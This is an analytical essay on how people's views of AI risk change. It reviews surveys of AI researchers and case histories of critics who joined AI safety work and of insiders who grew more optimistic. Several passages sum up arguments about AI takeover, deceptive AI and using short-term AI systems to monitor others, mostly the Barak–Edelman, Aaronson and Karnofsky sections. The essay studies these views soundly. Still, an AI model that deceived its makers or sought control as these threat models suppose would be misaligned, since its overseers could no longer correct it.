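### A few minutes of reading

If sceptics doubt the risk because they haven't seen the arguments, showing them the arguments should change some minds. Field tested this by randomly giving each participant one of four short passages. Three were Stuart Russell's explanation of the worry about alignment, an older warning by Bill Joy that dealt mostly with other technologies, and a vivid story by Leopold Aschenbrenner about the near future. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about preventing the malicious use of AI, which did not mention extinction.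 Participants rated the same nine statements before and after reading.

On average, readers became slightly more concerned, but the changes were too small to rule out chance, and readers of very different passages responded in much the same way. Field thinks this suggests that experts hold stable world views, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. He adds that people may be defensive or find it hard to revise their beliefs.

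The test is the part of his study that bears most directly on persuasion, because he assigned the passages people read. But it could have detected only a large effect. 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage. With two groups of that size, a difference must be about one point on the five-point scale to be detected reliably, which is roughly what would result if everyone in one group moved from "neutral" to "agree". Comparing each person's answers before and after is more sensitive, but would still miss a modest shift. The reading also took less than five minutes, while Gates's interviews with AI researchers lasted most of an hour.

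Among the participants who explained what they disliked about their passage, two objected to forecasts that simply extend a line on a graph. One compared the reasoning to that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted human-level AI from the growth in computing power, and noted that many people had already written essays against it. This reader knew and had rejected a similar argument, but he could still have scored zero on all four safety terms.

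### What AI authors think after more thought

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs much larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 2022 and 2023. In October 2023, 2,778 authors responded, about 15% of those contacted. Each was paid $50, and the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress.

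Respondents rated how much thought they had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The five answers, listed in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, ran from "very little" ("I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal" ("This has been a particular interest of mine"). Only 10.3% chose the top answer. Nearly everyone in the AI safety community would presumably have chosen it, so that community can't have made up much more than a tenth of the sample. This makes the survey less vulnerable than Field's to being skewed by a few committed insiders.

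AI authors who had thought about the subject a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Those who had thought about it little or very little gave a median of 5%. This gap is much smaller than the one between AI authors and the Harvard audience, who had chosen to attend and started at a median of about 50%.

The difference disappeared when the survey asked about a range of outcomes. Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad, of AI that can do every task better than people. Both groups gave a median of 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. Those who had thought more gave a median of 15% to extremely good outcomes, and the others gave 10%. People who have thought more seem to expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad.

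Another table by Grace and colleagues contains an error. It shows 71% of those who had thought a lot putting more than 10% on extremely bad outcomes, compared with 34% of the others. But the first group's median was 5%, and only 38% of the whole sample put at least 10% on such outcomes. The figures for good and bad outcomes in one column were probably swapped. If so, the correct comparison is 41% with 34%, which fits the other results.

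Grace and colleagues say it is unclear how to interpret the comparison. Thinking longer about a subject presumably improves a forecast, but people may think longer about it because it already worries them.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might lean towards alarm. AI Impacts replies that the median estimate of the chance of extinction would still be 5% if it counted only people who had at most talked about the subject a few times, few of whom can have joined the survey out of concern about AI risk. Many AI researchers apparently give extinction a 5% chance without having studied the arguments about AI risk, so an outsider who reads the literature and ends up at 5% may not have changed their estimate. However, some respondents may have written 5% to mean "unlikely".

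The survey also distinguishes between believing the problem matters and being willing to work on it. Some participants saw a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system will give you exactly what you ask for, which may not be what you want. In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But participants did not generally think it more valuable to work on than those other problems.

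### Ignorance on both sides

Each side can use surveys like these to call the other ignorant. The safety researchers in Field's sample knew slightly less about standard machine learning than their colleagues, especially about harder topics such as Markov random fields, a way of modelling dependencies among many uncertain quantities. A sceptic could conclude that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works. Many AI researchers already believe something similar. When Grace and colleagues surveyed them in 2023, 55% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research.

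The sceptic's version has the same weaknesses as Field's. It would rest on the same handful of safety researchers, and Markov random fields have little to do with whether a capable system would resist being shut down. Knowing the term "coherent extrapolated volition" is no better a test. The term refers to the proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, and someone can intelligently reject the case for AI risk without having heard of it.

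Other evidence suggests that technical knowledge does not calm people. The *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) asked students whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and about 40% agreed. Students who had taken a computer science class in AI were more likely to agree, and a difference that large would occur by chance only about one time in 200. The class may have made them more worried, but it is equally possible that students who expect AI to change the world sign up for classes about it.

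### Why one survey cannot show a change

All these comparisons record what people know and what they believe at the same moment. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 researchers have read the case for AI risk. A survey finds that 250 of the readers are worried, but only 150 of the 500 who haven't read it. At least three different histories could have led to this result:

| History | Readers worried before reading | Readers worried now | Non-readers worried now | Effect of reading |
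|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading persuades people | 150 | 250 | 150 | 100 more worried |
| Reading changes nobody | 250 | 250 | 150 | None |
| Reading reassures people | 300 | 250 | 150 | 50 fewer worried |

A single survey gives only the two "now" columns, which are the same in all three histories. Even if reading reassures people, readers can still be more worried than non-readers, because so many of them were worried when they started. Something like this may have happened among philosophers of religion, who are mostly theists even though their work seems to have pushed them slightly towards doubt.

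Asking readers what they used to think would help only if they remembered accurately. Adjusting statistically for age, job or country would not account for how worried they were before reading, because two academics of the same age can start out with very different degrees of worry.

Repeating a survey with new people shows how a profession changes, which helps in judging the outside-events explanation. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and hundreds of scientists signed public warnings. The date by which AI authors gave even odds that machines could do every task better than people moved from 2060 to 2047. But their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016, and the share who put it at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The share who wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more rose from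 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

These results count against the simplest version of the outside-events explanation, in which better AI frightens everyone who follows it. They can't show whether individual authors changed their minds. If a tenth of the profession had become alarmed while another tenth calmed down, the average could have stayed the same. Most of the people who answered in 2023 also hadn't answered in 2022, when the organisers invited authors from only two conferences, compared with six publication venues in 2023.

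### Following the same people

A panel survey, which follows the same people over time, could distinguish these histories because it would record how worried each researcher was before reading the arguments. Questions about jobs, grants and friends could also show whether belief rose before or after someone joined the AI safety community.

The Forecasting Research Institute started a panel of AI experts in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its first three rounds, which covered general AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social impact. In a round that began in April 2026, the institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for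 the public.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the experts did. The new answers might mean that superforecasters have changed their minds, that the two groups differ less on software than on mathematics, or that different people answered. A record of each person's forecasts could show which explanation is right. To learn whether engagement causes worry, the organisers would also need to track what each member had read about AI risk and when.

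Even then, members would choose what to read. Someone who has just begun to feel uneasy about AI may pick up a book on the subject, but would have become more worried even without it. Filtering can also happen inside a panel if members who find the questions silly stop answering, so the organisers would have to follow up with people who leave.

Taking part in the surveys may also change people's views. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three rounds and wrote more than 460,000 words in total to explain their forecasts. After a few years, they will have thought about the future of AI far more than most of their colleagues. The organisers could measure the effect by randomly assigning some researchers to answer only the first and last surveys.

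## Case histories of critics who joined

Some former critics wrote down part of what a panel survey would record about their beliefs before they joined the AI safety community. Holden Karnofsky evaluated charities, Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak study the theory of computation, Dylan Matthews was a journalist, and Yoshua Bengio helped to develop deep learning. All five once doubted the case for AI risk or set it aside, and later took it up in their work or in public. They differ in what changed first and in the reasons they give.

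### A critic who had done the reading

In 2012 Karnofsky was running GiveWell, which he had co-founded in 2007 to find the charities that save lives most cheaply. People kept asking GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend it. He had read most of Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality and everything else the institute's supporters had pointed him to, and had talked with them at length. He published the critique only on LessWrong.

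Karnofsky's first objection was to the institute's plan to work out how to build an AI with provably "Friendly" goals. He put the chance that switching on such a system would end in disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps scores routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Nearly all existing software can run as a tool, so he expected that very advanced AI could too. A tool would have no aims of its own and no reason to deceive anyone, and people could use it to work out how to make an agent safe.

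Finally, he doubted that theory written in 2012 would apply to whatever AI people eventually built. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet, and thought there was a more than 90% chance that its distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant. He also complained that the organisation had few impressive endorsements and had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

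Only some of this is scepticism about AI risk. Karnofsky called the prevention of human extinction a promising cause for donors, and his first objection implies that advanced AI agents are more dangerous than the institute hoped. He later said he had accepted since 2007 that extremely powerful AI was possible and that nothing guaranteed it would share human values. He therefore had less to change his mind about than someone who thinks the whole idea is science fiction.

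Insiders welcomed the critique. The institute's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and agreed that the complaints were either correct or had no clear published answer. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one reader called Karnofsky the type of person the institute desperately needed to hire. Yudkowsky replied there that getting the mathematics right for a tool would not be much easier than for an agent. A systems administrator described routinely letting programs act with as little human input as possible once they answer a question reliably, because that saves work. If other people do the same, safe tools will soon be turned into agents.

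### Why the experts were silent

Four years later, in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had gone from a sceptic to an advocate of funding work on AI risk. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* is the full version of his account and gives the order of events.

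The most important change was in how he interpreted experts' silence. In 2012 he assumed that every important subject has experts, and that computer scientists who ignored MIRI must have strong counterarguments they had not bothered to publish. The tool-agent distinction was his best guess at what those arguments were. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in AI, and they gave him the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, but had no definite reason to dismiss it. In June 2014 he wrote that his current guess was that people were neglecting a problem they could usefully work on.

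Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out and thought its message was much the same as MIRI's, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it attracted a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

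Technical progress contributed less to the change. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, made agents look easier to build than tools. His idea of a transparent tool also depended on being able to see how a system reached its conclusions, and deep learning seemed to make that very hard. Of the reasons he gives, these come closest to answering his 2012 objections directly.

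In terms of Trammell's model, Karnofsky had treated the experts as people who heard the case and rejected it, then discovered that many of them had never heard the first round of the argument. This was a good reason to stop counting their silence against the case, but not a reason to believe the case.

Karnofsky needed other grounds for belief, and one of them was his growing respect for the effective altruism community. That respect made him more inclined to trust the arguments associated with its members, but he respected them partly because they had noticed AI risk early. He acknowledges that his changes of mind drove one another. This risks double counting. The reception of Bostrom's book could raise his confidence in AI risk, which would raise his confidence in the community, which would then raise his confidence in AI risk again without any new evidence.

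He also discusses absorption, without using the word. He had liked the community's way of writing and arguing since discovering it, and for some years he treated this as a warning. He suspected that he and its members both gave too much weight to arguments in a particular kind of language, and he tried to become more like people with obvious achievements and less like those who seemed to "speak my language" but accomplish little. By 2016 he had given up this precaution, because accomplished people often turned out not to have thought much about the subject. He called his changing social circle a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who was well connected in the community, but said he had little social contact with its other members outside work.

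### Grants, a board seat and a marriage

After the change of belief, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite what it called strong reservations about the research, and then, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), another $3.75 million over three years. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The announcement disclosed that he lived with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

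The Amodeis later left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, where Dario is chief executive and Daniela is president. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that Karnofsky was working on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing the risks of powerful models.

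He changed his mind about ten years before taking that job, so the salary cannot have caused the change. In 2015 he had money to give, and MIRI was a small charity that wanted some of it. He did have something to gain from the wider community, which had brought GiveWell and Open Philanthropy attention, donors and strong job candidates. He lists this among the reasons his opinion of effective altruism improved.

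Karnofsky's later beliefs differed in some ways from the ones he had criticised. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said he had tried and failed to understand why people at MIRI were so sure that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, since it might give up very little by leaving humanity one planet. He argued that AI systems no smarter than people could take over if there were enough of them. He also thought that AI that did exactly what its owners wanted could be catastrophic if the owners were bad.

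In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded after he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky said he was "not exactly a neutral party". He explained that the main thing a non-profit can offer is neutrality, and that nobody would consider him neutral wherever he worked, so he might as well work at the company. This is an unusually frank description of how a personal tie can decide where someone works, but it doesn't explain his view of the risk, which he had reached before he was married.

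### An invitation from the comment section

Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had known about Yudkowsky and the AI risk community since about 2005 but avoided getting closely involved with them. In 2008 he published a blog post called *The Singularity Is Far*. His main objection was that even if superintelligent AI was a huge danger, people knew so little about it that anything they did at the time would probably be useless or make things worse.

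In *OpenAI!*, Aaronson traces his change of role to comments on his blog. In 2022, several readers asked what it would take for him to work on AI alignment. Treating this as an amusing hypothetical, he replied that, more than money, he would need a technical question that he might be able to answer and could approach from an unusual angle. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious. After many conversations with Leike and others, Aaronson decided that he was, and took a year's leave. He planned to work mostly from Texas, spend 30% of his time on his quantum computing centre and return to it fully afterwards.

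Aaronson gives two reasons for changing his mind. His former student Christiano had begun to build a mathematical theory of AI safety that drew on Aaronson's own field, complexity theory. For example, complexity theorists study how a weak computer can check the work of a much stronger one, and people may need to do the same with advanced AI. The larger reason was that GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, which generate text and images, now existed. They made worrying about general AI seem to him "more like prudence than like science fiction", and researchers could test their ideas on them.

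So he mostly changed his mind about whether anyone could do useful work. He says he became more optimistic about alignment research over the same 15 years in which Yudkowsky came to think humanity was almost certainly doomed. He also came to take the danger more seriously, but he gives no probability before or after, so it is unclear how much more.

Aaronson wrote that some rationalists might sneer at him for waiting until the subject was respectable, and he admitted that he had waited. He defended the delay by arguing that research programmes almost never succeed for decades against the opposition of mainstream scientists, and that a looser filter would have let in many dubious worries. He acknowledged that this defence might be self-serving. Scott Alexander gave a similar reason for ignoring most strange theories. If status did affect Aaronson, it held him back for years before it made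 the job attractive.

Aaronson's *Reform AI Alignment*, written five months into the job, set out eight disagreements with the branch of the field he called "Orthodox", represented by Yudkowsky and MIRI. He placed himself in a "Reform" branch, which worried at least as much about bad people using AI as about AI that deceives its makers. Its members expected a slow disaster that informed people could see coming, and wanted to win over the public and mainstream scientists. They also thought a hostile AI would need a power supply, a way to act in the physical world and probably human allies before it was much of a threat.

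Many outside critics hold these views too, but Aaronson now wrote "we", as in "We Reform AI-riskers". The Finnish data scientist also said "we", but she felt she was acting a part, while Aaronson used the word to state where he disagreed.

The comments on his post also gave Aaronson something like the test for an informed outsider. Daniel Kokotajlo, defending the Orthodox side point by point, thought four of Aaronson's eight summaries were lopsided but basically right and the other four were unfair. In one of those four, Aaronson described Orthodox believers as worrying mainly about an AI that turns on humanity within hours or days, although Yudkowsky had often suggested periods as long as six months. Other readers found the list accurate. Aaronson had known about the community for 17 years and worked in it for five months, and about half of his summaries passed with a strict judge, so a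 job in the field doesn't guarantee fluency.

### A sceptical essay with a research programme in it

In the same month, Barak, another theoretical computer scientist, published the essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* with Ben Edelman on LessWrong and Barak's blog. Aaronson welcomed it as a version of Reform alignment, and joked that within six months Barak would be living in a rationalist group house in Oakland.

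The essay distinguishes short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, from long-term ones, such as running a country or seizing control of the world. Unlike a bridge design, which people can check before building, a ten-year strategy can't be judged until it has run for years. Barak and Edelman argue that a takeover requires that someone build a powerful AI with long-term goals, and that such systems be much more useful in several key areas than AI with short-term goals. Otherwise people with good short-term AI could defend themselves. They accept the first condition for the sake of argument but doubt the second.

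Barak and Edelman's main reason is that the world is chaotic. A better model improves a weather forecast for next week, but no model can predict the weather on a given day next year, so past a certain point extra intelligence stops helping. They think strategy is similar. In test scores from the Swedish army, chief executives of large companies were about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

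These data cover a narrow range of human ability, so they can't show what a far more capable system would do with a company. One reader added that a hostile AI needs only one strategy that gives it a large advantage, so the essay's argument holds only if no such strategy exists.

Barak and Edelman also doubted that developers could easily train long-term planners. If each step of a plan has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end and the system is rewarded only for finishing, it would finish about 60% of its ten-step attempts but only 0.6% of its hundred-step attempts. On long plans, it would rarely get the reward it needs to learn. This was a fair description of reinforcement learning in 2022, when its successes were mostly in games. Developers have since used it to train far more capable agents, so the argument is now weaker, though these agents don't yet handle tasks on the scale of running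 a country.

The authors expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, and they took the danger from human misuse seriously. They also proposed that safety researchers build powerful systems restricted to short-term goals, use them to watch other systems and protect computers from attack, and study what deep networks represent internally.

Barak later joined OpenAI's alignment team. He could have done so without giving up any claim in the essay, because someone who expects people and short-term AI to keep control still has reason to build the tools they would need. The essay came before the job, so it can't show whether working at OpenAI changed his mind. His views, and not just his role, would have changed if he came to believe that only AI with long-term goals can compete, because he would have abandoned the main argument he made in 2022.

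### A journalist and the forecasts that came true

Matthews knew effective altruists as people who gave to malaria charities and campaigned for hens. In 2015 he covered one of the movement's conferences for the news site Vox and found that most people there wanted to talk about AI. Bostrom, Russell, Nate Soares and Elon Musk discussed it on the main panel. Matthews wrote that the movement could do enormous good for poor people and animals but was in danger of losing itself in speculation about a technology that did not exist. Most of the effective altruists he knew thought the article was very bad. He dislikes conflict, and their reaction made him sad, but he still thought he had a point.

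Matthews now works for the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. In 2026, he wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it was extremely obvious he had been wrong. He had assumed that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. They turned out to be worse at prediction than he had thought, or less interested in it. He had also been prejudiced against anything that sounded like futurism.

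Matthews is now much more willing to trust the people who were already expecting transformative AI more than ten years ago. Two forecasters from that group, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, were very accurate about AI in 2025. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and when Matthews wrote, the world was on course for $650 billion to $700 billion. Matthews is still extremely sceptical of a forecast of 30% annual economic growth, but in 2015 he would have dismissed it outright.

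His mistake was to dismiss the idea that AI could be hugely important. He doesn't say he should have adopted any particular estimate of the danger, and he notes that the people he met in 2015 disagreed about it then and still do. Events have shown that AI is hugely important, but people would invest heavily in it whether advanced AI turned out to be safe or lethal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of extinction risk. This community's good forecasts are a reason to listen to it about the pace of AI, but a much weaker reason to accept its views on whether advanced AI will be safe.

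Matthews also judges by people who succeeded. He names three he met in 2015: Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who shaped the personality of its model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded a safety research group. Someone at the same conference who spent the next decade on a wrong theory of AI would be harder to remember. Matthews does mention an earlier group of futurists, the Extropians, whose predictions were badly wrong.

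His essay doesn't say when he changed his mind, so readers can't tell from it whether he was convinced before his employer hired him. He discloses the job, and the progress he cites happened regardless of who pays him. But someone who had been absorbed into the community might write the same essay.

### The book that came first and the system that came second

Bengio began his career in 1986 and for most of it gave little thought to how AI could do harm. He later worked on ethical guidelines for AI and supported rules against discrimination and autonomous weapons. In 2019 he read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before its publication. He understood its warning about AI systems whose aims differ from people's, but he recalled in 2023, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, that the book did not change his "fundamental belief" that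 AI research was on a good course. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and would probably be so unlike existing systems that nobody could design safety measures for it yet.

When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed than he had expected. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing, although its makers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He had spent more than two years on his own method for adding that ability. His estimate for human-level AI dropped from decades or centuries to between five and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

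Yoshua Bengio's worry grew over the winter and spring of 2023, and he signed a public letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He began to read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. Unusually, he did his most serious reading after he had become alarmed, so the reading can't have started his alarm, though it probably deepened it.

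Russell may have helped persuade him, even if events seemed to make the difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher sees a 5% chance of human-level AI within 20 years and a 1% chance that people would then lose control of it. The combined risk is 0.05%. A book that raises the second number to 10% brings the risk only to 0.5%, which is easy to ignore. If ChatGPT then raises the first number to 90%, the risk jumps to 9%. Without the book, ChatGPT would have raised it only to 0.9%. If ChatGPT had come first, the book would have seemed to make the difference, because whichever comes second produces the larger jump.

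Bengio also cites fellow deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's argument that computers can share what they learn far faster than people can, since speech carries only about 39 bits per second. Hinton concludes that a system with human-level learning would soon have superhuman knowledge. ChatGPT changed Bengio's view of when that might happen, but he needed Hinton's argument to see why it would be dangerous.

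The pressures on him favored rejecting the belief he adopted. He had built his career and his sense of himself on the idea that his research was good for the world, and he writes that it was painful to consider that it might be harmful. He had no job in the AI safety community to protect. He does describe one personal influence, his 20-month-old grandchild, whom he often thought about. Concern for a grandchild can make a risk feel more important, but it doesn't change how likely the risk is.

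Bengio's account also supports Karnofsky's conclusion that the experts had no secret refutation of the alignment problem. Bengio was among the most eminent people in the field that had stayed silent, and he recalls never thinking to ask whether some knowledge or computer code might be too dangerous to share. His one real counterargument was that human-level AI was a long way off. Many other experts made the same forecast, which was reasonable until the systems improved.

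### What changed first

| Changed first | Person | What followed | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the danger | Karnofsky, between 2012 and 2015 | Grants, a seat on OpenAI's board, then a job at Anthropic | The experts had no hidden counterarguments |
| Belief in the danger | Bengio, from late 2022 to spring 2023 | A public letter, then more reading about AI safety | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
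| Belief that useful work was possible | Aaronson, by 2022 | A year's leave at OpenAI | GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, and a new mathematical theory |
| Role, as far as his 2022 essay can show | Barak | Any change of belief is not established | None in the essay, which predates the job |
| Unclear | Matthews, between 2015 and 2026 | A public retraction, after he had taken a job with the funder | AI progress that the community had expected |

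Aaronson seems to have changed his role more than his beliefs. He said he took the job because his view of what researchers could achieve had changed, and he still held many of a critic's opinions after he started. He did not come to accept the usual story of AI takeover. Barak may or may not have accepted it, since the essay and the job establish only that his role changed.

Outside events are the most widely supported explanation. Bengio, Matthews and Aaronson all give the progress of AI as their main reason, and it was a lesser reason for Karnofsky. Yet many millions of people used the same systems without becoming alarmed, and AI researchers' median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% through the release of ChatGPT. The critics who changed their minds because of events already knew the arguments, which Aaronson had met 17 years earlier. This suggests that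 detailed engagement may have a delayed effect, because a critic who is unconvinced by the arguments could still learn from them what would convince him. Neither the Harvard survey nor the two-month study of sceptics could have measured such an effect.

None of the five critics changed their minds simply by reading a good argument. Karnofsky read nearly everything in 2012 and remained a critic. *Human Compatible* did not change Bengio's basic view, and Matthews heard the case from its best-known advocates and then wrote against it. Arguments mattered to the five mainly in combination with something else, such as a new system or the discovery that experts had no answer.

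Filtering better explains why these critics kept listening than what they came to believe. They had reasons to stay engaged that most doubters lack. GiveWell's supporters kept asking Karnofsky about the Singularity Institute, Aaronson's readers raised the subject on his blog, and Matthews covered effective altruism for a living. Some also suited the community by temperament. Karnofsky, for example, enjoyed its essays years before he accepted its conclusions.

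Absorption is hardest to rule out for Matthews, because of the missing date, and it fits Bengio's case worst. Karnofsky moved to San Francisco just before his views began to shift. He says he learned there what AI researchers thought, which is evidence, but he learned it from friends and their colleagues, who were not a random sample. Aaronson could stay in Texas and keep his quantum computing centre, so he had a profession to return to if he changed his mind.

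### Taking the job

A convert's new job in AI risk doesn't by itself show whether they were honestly persuaded or slowly drawn in by friends, though critics sometimes treat it as evidence against the conversion. If someone becomes convinced that a technology might kill everyone, it would be odd for them to carry on with quantum computing or charity evaluation as if nothing had happened. Research and grantmaking take money, and the organisations that pay for work on AI risk mostly take the risk seriously. Someone whom friends had drawn in would probably accept the same job.

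The reply works well for the decision to work on AI risk, but less well for the choice of employer. Karnofsky, Aaronson and Barak all went to companies that build the most advanced systems, and someone convinced of the danger could still doubt that joining one is a good idea. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that many people think it inherently unethical. He disagrees because he believes most of the other companies would race ahead whatever Anthropic did, while a safety-minded company among the leaders can develop cheap precautions and press the rest to adopt them. He compares this to campaigners who persuaded food companies to promise cage-free eggs when they couldn't get a law passed. He would also like the whole industry to move a lot more slowly. These are serious arguments, but Karnofsky works for Anthropic, and he himself advises people to keep that in mind.

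A job can also affect whether someone changes their mind again. In 2015 Karnofsky could have decided that AI risk was overblown and suffered little more than embarrassment. If he decided today that Anthropic was making the world more dangerous, he would be turning against his employer, which his wife and brother-in-law run. His belief may be as well founded as before, but outsiders now have less reason to expect him to drop it if the evidence turned against it. The same is true of a professional sceptic whose income from books and lectures depends on arguing that AI risk is nonsense.

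### How the choice of cases affects the result

We can't tell from these histories how often critics join, because they leave out people who read just as much and stayed outside, as well as insiders who became less worried. The word "critic" also fits these people only loosely. Karnofsky accepted much of the case from the start, Aaronson mostly doubted that anyone could help, and Bengio paid the issue little attention. A convert who had argued for years that AI takeover was impossible would be better evidence that engagement can change a firm opponent's mind.

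The result also depends on when these people joined. Three of the five give reasons that depend on AI systems released since 2020. In a collection of people who joined before 2012, outside events would look much less important, and essays and friendships would look more important.

All the reasons come from the people themselves, and some are more respectable than others. A scientist is more likely to write that new evidence changed his mind than that he was lonely or that people at OpenAI flattered him. Karnofsky and Aaronson deserve credit for raising the awkward possibilities, but each judged his own case, and neither could know how he would have turned out with different housemates or without Leike's message. Karnofsky's 2012 critique and June 2014 note are more reliable on this point than any of the retrospective essays, because he wrote them before he knew where he would end up.

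Fame may matter more than any of this. Karnofsky directed donations, Aaronson had a well-known blog and a reputation in mathematics, and Matthews wrote for a national audience, so insiders had good reason to answer their objections carefully, invite them to talk and offer them work. An unknown programmer who posted the same objections at the time might have received much less attention.

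## Case histories of insiders who became optimists

Detailed engagement can also lower concern. Several people who worked on AI risk and knew its vocabulary and forums well came to think that the danger was smaller than their colleagues believed, or that some of the usual arguments for it were bad. Others in the field had been fairly hopeful for years.

### Relative optimists in 2019

In 2019 Asya Bergal, Robert Long and others at AI Impacts interviewed five researchers who were relatively optimistic that advanced AI would be safe. Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave worked on AI safety, while the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Ernest Davis did not. All five seemed to expect AI to improve without a sudden leap. Shah was hopeful mainly because he thought people would probably fix problems as they came up, and he gave about a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe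 without additional intervention.

A reader of the interviews pointed out that this left a 10% chance of things going wrong, and that Christiano and Gleave seemed to hold roughly similar views. An "optimist" inside the field could therefore be more worried than the median AI author in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, who gave 5%.

Bergal noticed that many of the reasons were not very technical. Some of the five expected developers to correct a faulty system instead of patching it and releasing it again. One argument was that problems that look hopeless are often solved within about ten years. She thought economists or sociologists might judge such claims better than safety researchers. Gleave and Shah said they understood other people's views much less well than they would have liked. The interviews show that, well before ChatGPT, someone could be hopeful and still work on AI safety, but these optimists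 had not reached their view by refuting the pessimists point by point.

### Quintin Pope's change of mind

Quintin Pope tried to refute the arguments for AI risk point by point. When he finished a degree in physics and applied mathematics in 2019, he thought AI was on course to end badly. He was particularly interested in alignment, and that autumn he began a doctorate in computer science at Oregon State University. *The conscience of AI*, a profile from the university in February 2024, reports that his research there made him less apprehensive. He and his supervisor, Xiaoli Fern, studied how little a film review had to change before a language model reclassified it from positive to negative.

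The experiment may have reassured him because its aim was to understand and repair such errors. Another student might have found it alarming, since a model that reverses its verdict after a few edits doesn't seem to be under control. By the time of the profile he put the chance of "pure AI doom" below 1%. He said that many arguments made before there was any real AI had turned out to be totally wrong.

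The research paper came out in 2021, and Pope began posting on LessWrong that December. His second post argued for "radical optimism" about interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. He seems to have arrived hopeful, at least about that subject, and two years of writing for the forum did not make him a pessimist.

By then Pope was clearly an insider. He wrote regular summaries of alignment papers and, with Alex Turner, developed shard theory, the idea that training gives a mind many small drives tied to particular situations instead of one overall goal. In a shard theory group at MATS, the training programme for newcomers, he also researched how to keep AI systems stable as they shape their own development.

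In March 2023 Pope published *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a reply to a podcast in which Yudkowsky had said that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope began with Hanson's observation that small groups with counterintuitive beliefs develop their own language, which outsiders seldom bother to learn, so outsiders' objections stay general. Pope had learned the language and could object to specific claims. The post received 359 points from LessWrong users, more than anything else he wrote there. Votes can reward effort as well as agreement, but users did not punish him for disagreeing with the forum's best-known writer.

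### Why AI might be easier to control than people

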